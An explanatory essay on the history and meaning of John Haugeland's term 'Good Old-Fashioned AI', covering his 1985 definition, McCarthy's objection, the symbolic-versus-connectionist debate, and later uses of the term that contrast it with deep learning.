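# John Haugeland's term "GOFAI" and its later uses

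## What did Haugeland mean by "Good Old-Fashioned AI"?

John Haugeland coined the name "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence", or GOFAI, in 1985 for the theory that people think by manipulating symbols in their heads, and for the attempt to build machines that think the same way. Later writers have extended it to all symbolic AI, and sometimes to any AI that engineers program by hand instead of training on data.

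The American philosopher John Haugeland (1945–2010) coined the term in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), a book for general readers. He worked at the University of Pittsburgh and later at the University of Chicago.

Most of the well-known AI programs of that time were symbolic. A programmer wrote down explicit, readable facts and rules, and the program searched through or combined them to reach an answer. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s, compared the present situation with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote around 1970, carried out typed English commands about toy blocks in a simulated world. John Ogilvie noted in the *Book Reviews* of *AI Magazine* (1986) that Haugeland discussed only these two programs at any length. Meanwhile, companies had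 begun to sell expert systems, which apply hand-written rules from specialists to one narrow job such as diagnosis.

In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, Haugeland described the idea behind this research. An intelligent system needs a lot of factual knowledge about the world and a flexible ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from it. Symbols seemed like the right medium for both because formal logic was already a kind of symbol manipulation, people had associated logic with thinking since Aristotle, and computers could now carry it out.

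### Two claims about people

On pages 112 and 113 of the book, Haugeland wrote that every GOFAI theory has to claim two things. The first is that we deal with things intelligently because we can think about them reasonably, though the thinking may be subconscious. The second is that our capacity to think reasonably amounts to an internal faculty for "automatic" symbol manipulation.

Both claims are about human beings, and either could be false. Much intelligent behaviour may not come from reasoning. Someone who rides a bicycle well, for example, is not obviously working anything out. Or reasoning may lie behind intelligent behaviour but use something other than symbols, as many connectionists, who model thought with trained networks of simple units, later argued. Haugeland openly accepted that the thesis could be wrong, calling it "empirically substantive" and not a tautology. Ogilvie likewise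 read him as neither for nor against AI, and as thinking that the field had some very good ideas that might turn out wrong.

By 2006 Haugeland believed that they had turned out wrong. Much of the evidence he gave Pagondiotis came from the problem of relevance, which he illustrated with an example that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had proposed in 1960. A program that translates "The box was in the pen" into another language has to work out that the pen is a playpen, since a typical box won't fit inside a fountain pen. The program can easily store the sizes of boxes, playpens and fountain pens, but it is hard for it to find out that size is what matters here, because the number of combinations of stored facts explodes. If the sentence "They never found the microfilm" comes first, the box may be tiny enough to fit inside a fountain pen.

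Haugeland knew of no argument that symbol manipulation was in principle unable to solve this problem. He judged the theory as a research programme that had stalled, and he gave even more weight to its neglect of perception and practical skill.

### Formal systems

Haugeland traced the theory to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that reasoning is "but reckoning". In *Semantic Engines*, written before he coined the term "GOFAI", Haugeland (1981) asked why three centuries passed before anyone made a science of this idea. One of the obstacles he found was the problem of the little man in the head. Whether a rule of inference applies to a thought depends on what the thought means, so someone inside the head seems to be needed to understand the thoughts and apply the rules. But that person would also have to think, and their thinking would still be unexplained.

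Haugeland's way around this obstacle starts with games. A formal system consists of tokens, a starting position, and rules that fix which moves are legal. In peg solitaire, for example, pegs fill every hole of a cross-shaped board except the one in the centre. A peg may jump over its neighbour into an empty hole, the player then removes the jumped peg, and the aim is to finish with a single peg in the centre. Nothing outside the board makes any difference. A peg is either in a hole or not, with no borderline cases, and a player can tell whether a move is legal by checking a finite number of things. Haugeland called a system with these properties digital.

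The material of a digital system doesn't matter, and Haugeland showed how far this goes with a domino game. Thirty-three dominoes, each marked with a letter and a numeral, lie in two baskets, labeled start and finish. The player switches a run of three, such as B4, C4 and D4, by moving each domino to the other basket. The rules allow this only when the middle domino and one of the others are in the start basket and the third is in the finish basket. The game is equivalent to peg solitaire, though it looks nothing like it. When the dominoes are laid out in the right order, every switch corresponds to a jump, so anyone who can solve one game can solve the other. If thinking is a formal system, brains and computers could run the same one.

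Haugeland describes a computer as an *automatic* formal system, a device that moves its own tokens according to the rules, like a chess set that plays by itself.

Algebra is a formal system too, but it has indefinitely many formulas. A short list of rules can cover them all only because every formula is an arrangement of a few letters and signs. The rule that lets a student cancel the same term on both sides of an equation applies to any equation with that structure. Haugeland had this sort of structure in mind when he wrote in 1985 that AI takes thoughts to be symbolic. On this view, a complex thought gets its meaning from its parts and how they fit together, and the simplest parts have arbitrary meanings, as the word "dog" does. The likeness to language is abstract, and he was not suggesting that people think in English.

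### The letter game

The tokens described so far have no meaning. Haugeland insisted that chess, logic and mathematics are "equally meaningless" as formal systems. In a later essay, "What Is Mind Design?" (1996), he used a game played on fifteen letters to explain how tokens come to stand for something.

A finished game is a short string such as "HDJ A N". Suppose the strings are arithmetic in code. Ten digits, four operations and an equals sign make fifteen signs, so there are 15 × 14 × 13 × … × 1, or about 1.3 trillion, ways to pair them with the letters. "HDJ A N" reads as 2 × 4 = 8 under one pairing and as 8 − 6 = 2 under another. Both equations are true, so this string alone isn't enough to tell which pairing is right.

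More strings can rule out schemes. If the rules also allowed "HDH A J" (an invented case, not one of Haugeland's), the multiplication scheme would turn it into 2 × 2 = 4, but the subtraction scheme would turn it into the false equation 8 − 8 = 6. Out of more than a trillion schemes, only one makes every game true. This would be very unlikely if the letters had nothing to do with arithmetic, so a reader has good reason to treat them as symbols for numbers and operations. A formal system whose tokens have meanings like this is an *interpreted* one.

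This also removes the need for a little man inside the machine who knows arithmetic. The rules of the letter game refer only to the letters, and a machine that follows them mechanically will still produce only arithmetical truths.

### When a program's steps are reasoning

An interpreted system that produces truths is still far from one that thinks. Programs often write strings of symbols between receiving a question and answering it, and in the 1996 essay Haugeland asked when those strings count as reasoning. He required that the system handle an open-ended range of problems and that it actually use those strings to reach its answers.

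Each of Haugeland's two conditions excludes a different kind of system. One excludes a pocket calculator, which goes through meaningful steps and gets its sums right but can do nothing else. Calling those steps reasoning explains no more than calling them calculation. The other excludes a program that looks up an answer in a table and then prints a derivation of it. Every line of the derivation could be true and follow from the one before, but the derivation would have played no part in producing the answer.

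Haugeland added that a machine is not an example of GOFAI merely because it converses in coherent English. Conversation is output, and whether the machine counts as GOFAI depends on how it produces its sentences.

Taken together, the 1985 book and the 1996 essay give GOFAI four features, though Haugeland never set them out as a list:

1. The system has symbols inside it that mean something.
2. The steps it takes with those symbols actually produce its answers.
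3. It can deal with an open-ended range of problems.
4. People think this way too.

The claim about people comes from the 1985 book. Readers leave it out more easily than the other items on the list, because a programmer can satisfy those without having a view about psychology.

Newell and Simon had published a similar thesis in 1976, the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is, roughly, a machine that builds and transforms symbol structures. They held that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". If symbols are sufficient, somebody could in principle build an intelligent machine out of them. If they are necessary, anything with general intelligence is a symbol system, including people, which comes close to Haugeland's claim about an inner faculty. But Newell and Simon's statement leaves open where intelligent behaviour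 comes from, while a GOFAI theory in Haugeland's sense has to trace it to reasonable thought.

### What Haugeland left out

On page 5 of the book, long before the label appears, Haugeland said he would discuss AI only as a branch of cognitive science and ignore expert systems and other commercial ventures that made "no pretense of developing or applying psychological principles". Expert systems usually lack range too, since a program that diagnoses blood infections can't do much else, but he didn't give that as his reason for excluding them.

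Haugeland used "AI" to mean the attempt to make "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense". The same program might therefore fall inside or outside his subject, depending on what its makers claim for it. A psychologist who offers a rule-based program as a model of how people solve puzzles is testing a theory of mind, while a company that sells the same program to schedule deliveries is not. Ogilvie noted in *AI Magazine* that Haugeland did not treat AI in the book as a particular collection of tools and techniques.

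Haugeland also set aside the question of whether computers might have an alien kind of intellect, like that of Martians or squids. His hunch was that "human chauvinism" is built into our concept of intelligence. The concept could still apply to other creatures, but he thought it is the only one we have, and that without it we wouldn't know what we were talking about. He did not argue for this hunch at any length, which matters for the objection John McCarthy soon raised.

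### Why "old-fashioned"?

Haugeland told Pagondiotis that the phrase was a comment on the state of the field. The symbolic approach had dominated AI, cognitive psychology and even linguistics for about a quarter of a century, but by the mid-1980s its influence was weakening. Many younger scientists were moving towards new ideas, especially connectionist systems.

The dates fit this only loosely. David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues brought connectionism to a wide audience with the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* in 1986, the year after Haugeland's book. Research on networks was already under way (John Hopfield's influential paper appeared in 1982), and a philosopher of cognitive science could well have seen which way the students were going. But there is little sign that Haugeland wrote the book with connectionism in mind as the rival. Its chapters run from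 the history of modern philosophy through formal systems, semantics and computer architecture to "Real machines" and "Real people". Ogilvie went through them in turn in his review and mentioned no network models. He complained that the book had too little on current work, but his examples, Roger Schank's research on language and the study of knowledge representation, were both symbolic. This is weak evidence, because a two-page review could easily pass over a few paragraphs on networks. Haugeland's recollection of the mood of the time is believable, but he was probably more definite about connectionism in looking back than he would have been in 1985.

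Haugeland also had another use for a special name. In *Semantic Engines* he still called the theory "AI", and he had to warn readers that the term was narrower than its words suggest. It covered only systems whose designers had specified them as computational structures. An intelligent robot wired and programmed by IBM would probably count, but an android that DuPont brewed out of synthetic organic material probably would not, however clever it was. Once the theory had its own name, the warning was unnecessary. Haugeland didn't name the alternatives until 1996, when he grouped them as "new-fangled AI".

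### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 and invented the programming language LISP. Haugeland later named him, with Newell and Alan Turing, among those who had made it clear that computers could manipulate any symbols, not just numbers. McCarthy did not recognise the AI described in Haugeland's book as the field he worked in.

McCarthy worked on a review of Haugeland's book over the winter of 1986–87, and several drafts survive. The earliest, *Review of John Haugland's "Artificial Intelligence"* (1986), whose title misspells the name, is a page of notes from December. The drafts of 25 January and 8 February 1987 open by saying that Haugeland had got the very idea "essentially correct". By 6 March the opening was "Alas, John Haugeland has got the Very Idea wrong", though McCarthy still called the book excellent. Almost three years later, his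 publication list in *Biography of John McCarthy* (1989) still gave the review as "to appear in SIAM News". The change of opening is a reason not to treat any one draft as his settled verdict, and a printed version, if one followed, may have differed again.

One objection, however, barely changes in wording from December to March. McCarthy wrote that GOFAI rests on the theory that intelligent *behaviour* "can be realized computationally", not on the theory that intelligence is computation. He left the question of how far human intelligence works digitally to psychologists and physiologists.

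McCarthy gave hormones as an example. Suppose hormone levels in the blood determine some of our decisions through a continuous process that doesn't involve symbols. A programmer could then add a digital simulation of the hormones to the reasoning program, and the result would still behave intelligently, unless the chemistry was too extensive to simulate in practice. On Haugeland's definition, the same discovery would count against GOFAI, because some of what makes people act intelligently would not be symbol manipulation. McCarthy wrote in the December notes that he thought human thinking was in substance computational, but he didn't want AI to depend on that.

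The two men therefore disagreed about what kind of claim the thesis was. Haugeland had written that it was a claim about the world that could be false. McCarthy copied the sentence into the March draft and answered underneath, "No, it's more like an open mathematical conjecture." In his view, AI is a branch of computer science, like linear programming, and studies how a machine should decide how to reach goals with limited information and computing power. Facts about the brain can't refute a conjecture about what some program could do. He also thought it was a mistake to leave out expert systems, since their abilities and limits showed how far AI had advanced as a science.

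Haugeland's text contains two replies to McCarthy, and the much better one is that Haugeland had restricted his subject in advance. The sentence McCarthy attacked is about GOFAI "as a branch of cognitive science", and Haugeland had already said on page 5 that he would discuss only this kind of AI. McCarthy quoted that passage too, and took the restriction to be the error. But an author may define a new term as he likes, and the claim about people was part of Haugeland's definition of GOFAI from the start.

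The other reply is Haugeland's reason for choosing that subject. He wrote that the only theoretical reason to take AI more seriously than "clockwork fiction" was the suggestion that our own minds work on computational principles. This is hard to accept, because the abilities McCarthy listed as necessary for intelligent behaviour pose theoretical problems whether or not people solve them the way machines do. They include searching for a strategy that reaches a goal, and storing information without knowing in advance how anyone will use it. The remark about human chauvinism would help if Haugeland had shown that nothing can be intelligent without working as we do, but he had not tried to.

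McCarthy's own programme still matches much of the definition. He wanted machines that represent facts in logic and infer answers from them, and he thought AI relevant where "the information situation is open-ended". His programme therefore has meaningful symbols, steps that produce the answer and an open range of problems. He departed from the definition only by declining to make the claim about people a condition of success, so by the 1985 definition his work is symbolic AI but not GOFAI.

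## How was the term used in the dispute over connectionism?

Connectionism took off faster than people inside AI had expected. Seymour Papert had written a famous book with Marvin Minsky on the limits of early networks. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), he recalled a planning meeting late in 1985, the year Haugeland's book came out, and said he would not have believed anyone who predicted there that networks would soon be discussed in the *New York Times Book Review*. In the dispute that followed, the main papers called the symbolic theory "classical" or "symbolic". Haugeland applied the term "GOFAI" to the dispute in 1996, and over the next decade it came to suggest a programme that had failed.

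### How a network computes

A connectionist network consists of simple units linked by connections. Each unit has a numerical activation level, and each connection has a numerical weight, which may be negative. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Paul Smolensky (1988) gives the basic rule that a unit influences its neighbour by its own activation times the weight of the connection. A typical unit adds up the influences on it and converts the sum into its own activation by a fixed formula. In the simplest case, it switches on when the sum passes a threshold. The input units receive their activations from outside the network, activity spreads along the connections, and the activations of the output units encode the answer. Many networks also have "hidden" units between the input and output units.

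Papert describes a small network that learned to tell whether two inputs, each a one or a zero, are different. Weights that do this are easy to find by hand, as in this invented example. One hidden unit switches on when at least one input is on, and another switches on only when both are. They connect to the output unit with weights of 1 and −1, and the output unit has a threshold of one half. If exactly one input is on, the output unit receives 1 and switches on. If both are on, it receives 1 − 1 = 0 and stays off, as it does when neither is on. Without hidden units, no choice of weights works, because each input alone would have to push the output unit past its threshold, and both together would then switch it on too.

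A learning procedure, rather than a person, set the weights of the network Papert describes over 2,232 rounds of training. In each round, the network received one of the four possible pairs of inputs and a signal showing whether its response was right. The trained network gives the right answers, but the rule "say yes when the inputs differ" is not written down anywhere in it.

### Why a network has no tokens

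In "What Is Mind Design?" (1996), Haugeland held that such a network contains no formal tokens. The pegs in peg solitaire are formal tokens because each peg is either in a hole or not, and the game consists of moving them around. In a network, activations and weights can vary continuously, so there is no sharp line between neighbouring states, and nothing gets moved from place to place. A network's knowledge is in its weights, and usually no single weight stands for a single fact.

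Researchers usually run their networks on ordinary digital computers, which manipulate tokens, but Haugeland argued that this doesn't make the networks themselves token manipulators. He compared the researchers to a weather service, which uses a digital computer to simulate the atmosphere without making the atmosphere digital. Smolensky added that the symbols in a program that simulates a network stand for activations and weights, which don't correspond to the concepts people consciously use. A GOFAI program about boxes has a symbol that means "box", while the simulation has a numeral that gives the activation of a unit, such as unit 412.

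### GOFAI and "new-fangled AI"

GOFAI is a research tradition with a single basic idea, that thinking is internal symbol manipulation. Haugeland used "new-fangled AI", or NFAI, for every scientific approach to the mind that does without that idea, rather than for a single rival school. NFAI includes connectionism. It also includes embodied approaches, which start from a body acting in its surroundings, as Varol Akman noted in a 1998 review of *Mind Design II*, the anthology that opens with Haugeland's essay.

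The newer approaches in the anthology have little in common beyond what they reject. Rodney Brooks describes robots that work without an internal model of the world. Timothy van Gelder argues that cognitive systems aren't computers, and would rather model cognition on the governor that regulates a steam engine. His approach is meant to differ from connectionism too. Evidence against one of these approaches may not count against the others, whereas evidence that people don't think in symbols would count against every GOFAI theory. Haugeland also included critics of connectionism, although Akman thought the book strongly favoured the newer approaches.

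Haugeland saw strengths in both networks and GOFAI. Networks are good at finding similarities among patterns, recognising a pattern that recurs with small changes, and filling in missing parts, as people do when they recognise a friend whose face is half hidden. GOFAI is good at grammar and inference. A rule of grammar applies to every sentence of a certain form, whatever words are in it, and a symbol system can encode such a rule directly. It was much less clear how a network could learn one from examples.

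### The implementation argument

Success with patterns would not refute GOFAI if the network turned out to be the hardware on which the mind's symbols run. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, gave the best-known version of this argument. In outline:

1. A theory of mind has to say what our mental representations are and how thinking transforms them.
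2. The same symbol manipulation can run on very different materials, so the material is not part of that theory.
3. Suppose that the brain is a connectionist network, and that what it does is carry out symbol manipulation.
4. Then the network is one of the possible materials, and a description of it tells us how the brain runs the mind's program.
5. The theory of what the program does is still the symbolic one.

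Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that a VAX, a common computer of the time, is also a network in which excitation spreads among elements that behave roughly like threshold units. But at the level where it processes representations, it is still a conventional symbol-manipulating machine.

The argument depends on the supposition in step 3, so Fodor and Pylyshyn needed a reason to think that the mind does manipulate symbols. They found one in what they called systematicity. Any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. But someone who learned English by memorising a huge phrase book might well know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

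Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic too, because anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John. A symbolic theory explains this easily, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. In a simple network, one node might stand for "A and B" and another for "A". Training can strengthen the connection between them, but the "A" node is not part of the "A and B" node as the letter "A" is part of the written formula "A and B". Nothing in this design prevents a mind from having one thought about John and the girl without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn were also prepared to bet that animals are systematic. They doubted that anyone would find a creature that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but can't learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger.

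### Smolensky's answer

Smolensky's paper came out in the same year. It answers the implementation argument, though it was not written as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper, because theirs already cites it. Smolensky accepted much of the reasoning. He wrote that if networks merely implemented symbolic programs that gave an exact and complete account of behaviour, that would be a "genuine defeat" for the research programme he believed many connectionists were pursuing, but he denied that networks did this.

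On his view, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. In a model of how English verbs form the past tense, the word "go" is a large pattern of activity over units that stand for fine details of sound. The exact laws hold between the units. Any description in terms of whole concepts will be incomplete, informal or only approximately true. Symbolic rules can still be useful as rough descriptions of what the network does.

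Smolensky kept a role for the symbolic theory. He thought a program applying rules was a natural model of what people do when they deliberately follow instructions one at a time, as a beginner in physics might. He wanted networks to explain intuition, in which he included perception, fluent speech and nearly all skilled performance.

Haugeland required that a GOFAI system's symbolic steps actually produce its answers, and Fodor and Pylyshyn likewise required that the structure of the symbols cause the behaviour. If Smolensky was right that the symbolic description is only approximate, something below the level of the symbols causes the behaviour, and a mind like that isn't GOFAI even if its behaviour often looks rule-governed.

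This is hard to test by watching for departures from the rules, because Fodor and Pylyshyn also expected departures, since behaviour depends on memory and the brain's material as well as on symbols. For example, "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" is grammatical, but almost nobody can follow it. David Rumelhart and James McClelland took such sentences as a sign that unlimited embedding is not essential to human language. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed the difficulty to limited resources, and noted that people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which also puts clauses inside clauses.

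Neither side could settle the matter in 1988. Smolensky said it was "far from clear" that networks had enough computational power for high-level thought, and expected a serious empirical assessment to take at least a decade. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Their objection weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's picture of connectionism, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma that McLaughlin describes in *Systematicity redux*. If a network can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind's architecture, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to the symbolic theory. Researchers needed a network that was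 systematic for some other reason. They had proposed quite a number of models by the time of Niklasson and van Gelder's *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), but it was generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

### What the participants called it

"GOFAI" seems to have been used mainly by Haugeland and the philosophers around him. Fodor and Pylyshyn called the theory they were defending "Classical", Smolensky called it the "symbolic paradigm", and Chater and Oaksford combined the two names into "Classical Symbolic Paradigm". Papert contrasted "connectionists" with "programmers". McCarthy had used "GOFAI" in his drafts on Haugeland's book, but when he commented on Smolensky's paper later in 1987, in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, he wrote of a "symbolic level". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to the "classical theory of the mind".

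The theory these other names referred to was still close to the one Haugeland had defined, because both were about people. Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted that the theory was meant literally, as a hypothesis that symbol structures correspond to real physical structures in the brain. Smolensky used "the symbolic paradigm" to mean writing AI-like programs as models of human psychology, though he added that its basic hypotheses also covered most of mainstream AI.

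The two sides did not describe quite the same theory, however. Smolensky took the classical view to be that experts and native speakers unconsciously follow rules much like the ones a beginner follows consciously. Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that connectionists kept making this mistake. On their account, a classical machine needs explicit symbols to work on, but its rules can be built into it without being written down anywhere. Haugeland's definition is also about symbols and what happens to them, so equating GOFAI with hand-written rules is closer to Smolensky's version of the theory than to Fodor and Pylyshyn's.

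### How the name became a verdict

Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, wrote in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) that Haugeland thought symbolic AI had failed and called it "Good Old Fashioned AI". He added that the name had been "widely accepted as capturing symbolic AI's current status". Dreyfus was no longer using the term for a theory of how people think, but for symbolic AI in general, with the implication that it had failed.

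That fairly described what Haugeland thought by then, but not what he had meant by the name in 1985, when he treated the theory as an open empirical question. Even in the 1996 essay he denied that the programme was bankrupt. In the 2006 interview with Pagondiotis he said that the programme "got itself mired down in a tangle, and then collapsed", and that the symbolic approach had been misguided.

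Haugeland's doubts about GOFAI went back to graduate school. In an interview for Peter Baumgartner and Sabine Payr's *Speaking Minds* (1995), he recalled taking a seminar on AI that Dreyfus, one of his teachers, taught with Michael Scriven. The two teachers disagreed seriously, and Haugeland was impressed by Dreyfus's side and helped him formulate his argument. The interview is titled "Farewell to GOFAI?" and is the only one of the book's twenty interviews to use the word in its title. The question mark fits the position Haugeland took a year later, when he denied that the programme was bankrupt.

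Most of the evidence he gave in 2006 was old. He called the problem of relevance, the difficulty of working out which stored facts matter in a given case, the defining problem of GOFAI. He said the field had struggled with it for at least a generation from about 1970, with results "never better than dismal". His example, "The box was in the pen", dates from 1960. The most likely explanation for his harsher verdict is that another ten years had passed without a solution.

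Dreyfus explained why a popular remedy, Minsky's "frames", did not help. Minsky had proposed that programmers store descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter there. A nursery frame could include the facts that pens in nurseries are playpens and that boxes fit inside them. But a translation program would have to select that frame before it had determined what sort of pen the sentence was about. If it used another frame to recognise the situation, it would need a way to select that one too, and so on without end.

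Some of GOFAI's rivals also had difficulty with relevance. Brooks's robots consulted their sensors instead of a stored description of the world that could go out of date. Dreyfus thought this an important advance, but he also thought Brooks had avoided the problem without solving it. The robots responded only to a small, fixed set of features, so their designers had settled in advance what could be relevant. Difficulty with relevance was therefore not enough to show that the mistake lay in using symbols.

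Haugeland thought GOFAI's deeper fault was that it neglected perception and skill. Because the approach grew out of symbol manipulation, its researchers concentrated on language and treated seeing and acting as mere "interfaces" that carried information in and out of the real system. Besides using language, people read maps, make drawings, operate machines and keep up complicated social practices. Haugeland held that language and these skills depend on each other so closely that neither could be what it is without the other. If so, researchers could not finish the language part first and attach a body to it later. He thought they had left skills aside because nobody had any serious idea how to build them.

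Pagondiotis also asked Haugeland about John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following instructions in English. Searle concluded that a machine running the same instructions would understand nothing either, however well it performed. Haugeland agreed that the man wouldn't understand Chinese, but called this beside the point because the man plays only the part of the processor, and the hope had been that the whole system would understand. He thought that hope was disappointed for reasons unrelated to Searle's argument.

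## How did GOFAI become the usual contrast to deep learning?

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest in recognising what is in a photograph. Each program had five guesses per picture. The network got all five wrong for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. This was an early success for deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data. As deep learning spread, people wanted a short name for the AI that came before it. "GOFAI" was convenient because Dreyfus and others already used it for symbolic AI in general.

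In 1985 Haugeland asked whether people think by manipulating symbols. The later contrast between GOFAI and deep learning changed the question to one about engineering, namely whether somebody wrote a program's knowledge into it or the program learned it from data.

### From a theory to a set of methods

Margaret Boden's chapter "GOFAI" in *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defined the term as classical symbolic AI. She distinguished technological AI, which builds useful systems, from psychological AI, which develops theories to explain the mind, and wrote that both use every method in the field, including GOFAI. Her definition therefore covers programs that aren't meant to explain the mind, such as a delivery company's rule-based scheduling program. Haugeland excluded such programs because nobody offers them as theories of how people think.

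Boden also warned readers against using "AI" to mean only GOFAI, since the field included connectionism, evolutionary programming and some kinds of robotics. Twelve years later the habit had reversed, and William Rapaport (2026) reported in *Has AI Succeeded?* that the general public and even many researchers now take AI to be the study of deep learning, especially of large language models, which are networks trained to predict text.

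Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, defines GOFAI as "logical, symbolic, and knowledge-based techniques". He cites page 112 of Haugeland's book, where Haugeland began to set out his two claims about people. Those claims are a psychological theory, which Rapaport's definition does not mention.

Rapaport connects the mind with AI as a whole. He writes that AI, in its original sense, is the study of how much of cognition is computable, and that it will fall short only if some essential part of cognition is not. If people turned out to think with neural networks and without symbols, GOFAI in Haugeland's sense would be false, but AI in Rapaport's sense could still succeed because neural networks are computable too. McCarthy had defended a similar position in his drafts on Haugeland's book.

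Some later authors kept the theory. *Interaction and resistance* (2016), a paper on human-computer interaction, describes GOFAI as the view that processing symbols by their form is sufficient for intelligence, and perhaps necessary. The paper explains that this view was good news for AI because a computer can reproduce any such processing. If human thought consists of it, a machine that reproduces it will be intelligent, and only technical problems remain. This is close to Haugeland's account, but like Newell and Simon's hypothesis, it leaves open whether intelligent behaviour has to come from reasonable thought.

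### The simplest logical agent

In the 2021 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave the name a much smaller scope. They said GOFAI corresponds to "the simplest logical agent design", a program that stores facts and rules as sentences of logic and deduces from them what to do. Such a program runs into what they call the qualification problem, which is that a programmer can't list every exception to a rule. For example, the rule that a car starts when the driver turns the key fails if the car has a flat battery, an empty tank or a blocked exhaust, and there will always be other exceptions.

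Russell and Norvig agreed that this is a real difficulty, but said it affects one style of programming, not computers in general. Probabilistic reasoning works better because a program can give the car a 97% chance of starting and let the remaining 3% cover all the faults nobody listed. They also pointed to deep learning's success at tasks that people find hard to reduce to rules.

The appeal to probability is weaker against GOFAI as Haugeland defined it, because many probabilistic programs still manipulate symbols. A Bayesian network might have one named variable for a car's battery and another for its fuel, with explicit numbers for how each affects the chance that the car starts. Haugeland never required symbols to express certainties, so a theory that people reason with such variables in their heads could still be GOFAI. It would also face the problem of relevance, because the system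 would still need some way to determine which variables matter.

Boden had described the 2010 edition of the same textbook as "weighted more heavily towards GOFAI". That could hardly be true on Russell and Norvig's definition, which covers only the simplest logical agent, one of many designs in the book. They would describe much of what Boden called GOFAI as an improvement on it.

### Two waves

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, called GOFAI "first-wave" AI and placed deep learning in the second wave. Smith stayed closer to Haugeland than Boden or Rapaport did. He attributed to the first wave the beliefs that intelligence is essentially thought, that logical inference is the best model of thought, and that perception is lower-level and less demanding. He added a fourth belief, that the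 world comes already divided into distinct objects with definite properties.

Smith considered this last belief GOFAI's worst mistake. On a map, the islands in a bay have clean outlines and are easy to count. In an aerial photograph, rocks, shallows and reeds run into one another, and the number of islands depends on why somebody is counting. A symbolic program starts from something like the map, because its programmer has already decided what the objects are. A deep network can start from the photograph, and Smith thought this explained much of the second wave's success.

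Describing GOFAI and deep learning as waves fits their popularity better than their history. Researchers were already training simple neural networks in the 1950s, and the connectionists of the 1980s were training networks with hidden layers. Rapaport notes that researchers have always pursued both approaches and still do.

### Can GOFAI learn?

When GOFAI came to be contrasted with deep learning, learning became the most obvious difference. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) applies the name to systems that use "human-programmed expertise" and treats expert systems as typical, though Haugeland had excluded them. According to the paper, such systems are brittle and may fail catastrophically just outside the area their rules cover, while machine learning tends to degrade more gracefully, with slightly flawed data leading to slightly worse results.

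*Don't Forget Imagination!* (2025) states that GOFAI methods do not give models the ability to learn. It also says that logic-based methods got the unflattering name "GOFAI" because they fell so far short of neural networks. That cannot be the origin of the name, because Haugeland coined it in 1985, when neural networks had few successes.

The claim about learning is wrong as a general statement about symbolic AI. Boden's references for her chapter on GOFAI include a 1980 study by Michalski and Chilausky, who compared two ways of building an expert system for soybean diseases. Specialists supplied one set of rules, and a program worked out the other from examples of diseased plants. The program's rules gave better diagnoses, and people could read them like any other rules, although nobody had written them by hand. Haugeland's definition also doesn't specify where a system's symbols and rules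 come from. It could hardly have excluded learning, since it was a theory about people, who do learn.

*Don't Forget Imagination!* has a better argument against the theory that Haugeland described. Mathematicians rely heavily on intuition when they look for a proof, and the paper treats symbolic inference as a way to write down and verify results already obtained. If that is right, a written proof resembles the derivation that a program prints after looking up its answer in a table, which Haugeland refused to count as reasoning. The comparison is not exact, because checking a proof often uncovers a mistake, and the mathematician then has to look for another proof. The formal steps can therefore affect the answer, even if they rarely suggest it.

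### AlphaGo and Siri

In its broadest sense, "GOFAI" means any program that engineers build with explicit instructions for a single task. People who use the term this way have cited AlphaGo and Apple's original Siri as examples.

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, fits badly. DeepMind trained one network on records of strong players' games to suggest promising moves. It trained another, on games the program played against itself, to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo explored a tree of possible continuations:

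1. It followed moves that the first network rated highly or that had turned out well so far.
2. It judged the position it reached, partly with the second network and partly by playing the game out quickly to the end.
3. It used the result to update its estimates of the moves that had led there.
4. After many repetitions, it played the move it had explored most often.

Programmers wrote AlphaGo's search procedure explicitly. But a typical Go position offers around 250 legal moves, too many for a program to follow them all to the end of the game, so it needs a good way to choose which ones to try. AlphaGo chose using the weights of its neural networks, which no programmer had written. Rapaport accordingly mentions systems that win at Go when he describes the popular, deep-learning sense of AI. AlphaGo has thus served as an example of both GOFAI and deep learning.

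Siri is a better example because its designers built it around hand-made models of subjects such as restaurants and events. The model of a booking had places for the number of guests and the time, so if a user asked for a table for two, Siri could ask for the time. Even so, it depended on statistical speech recognition and handled many kinds of request.

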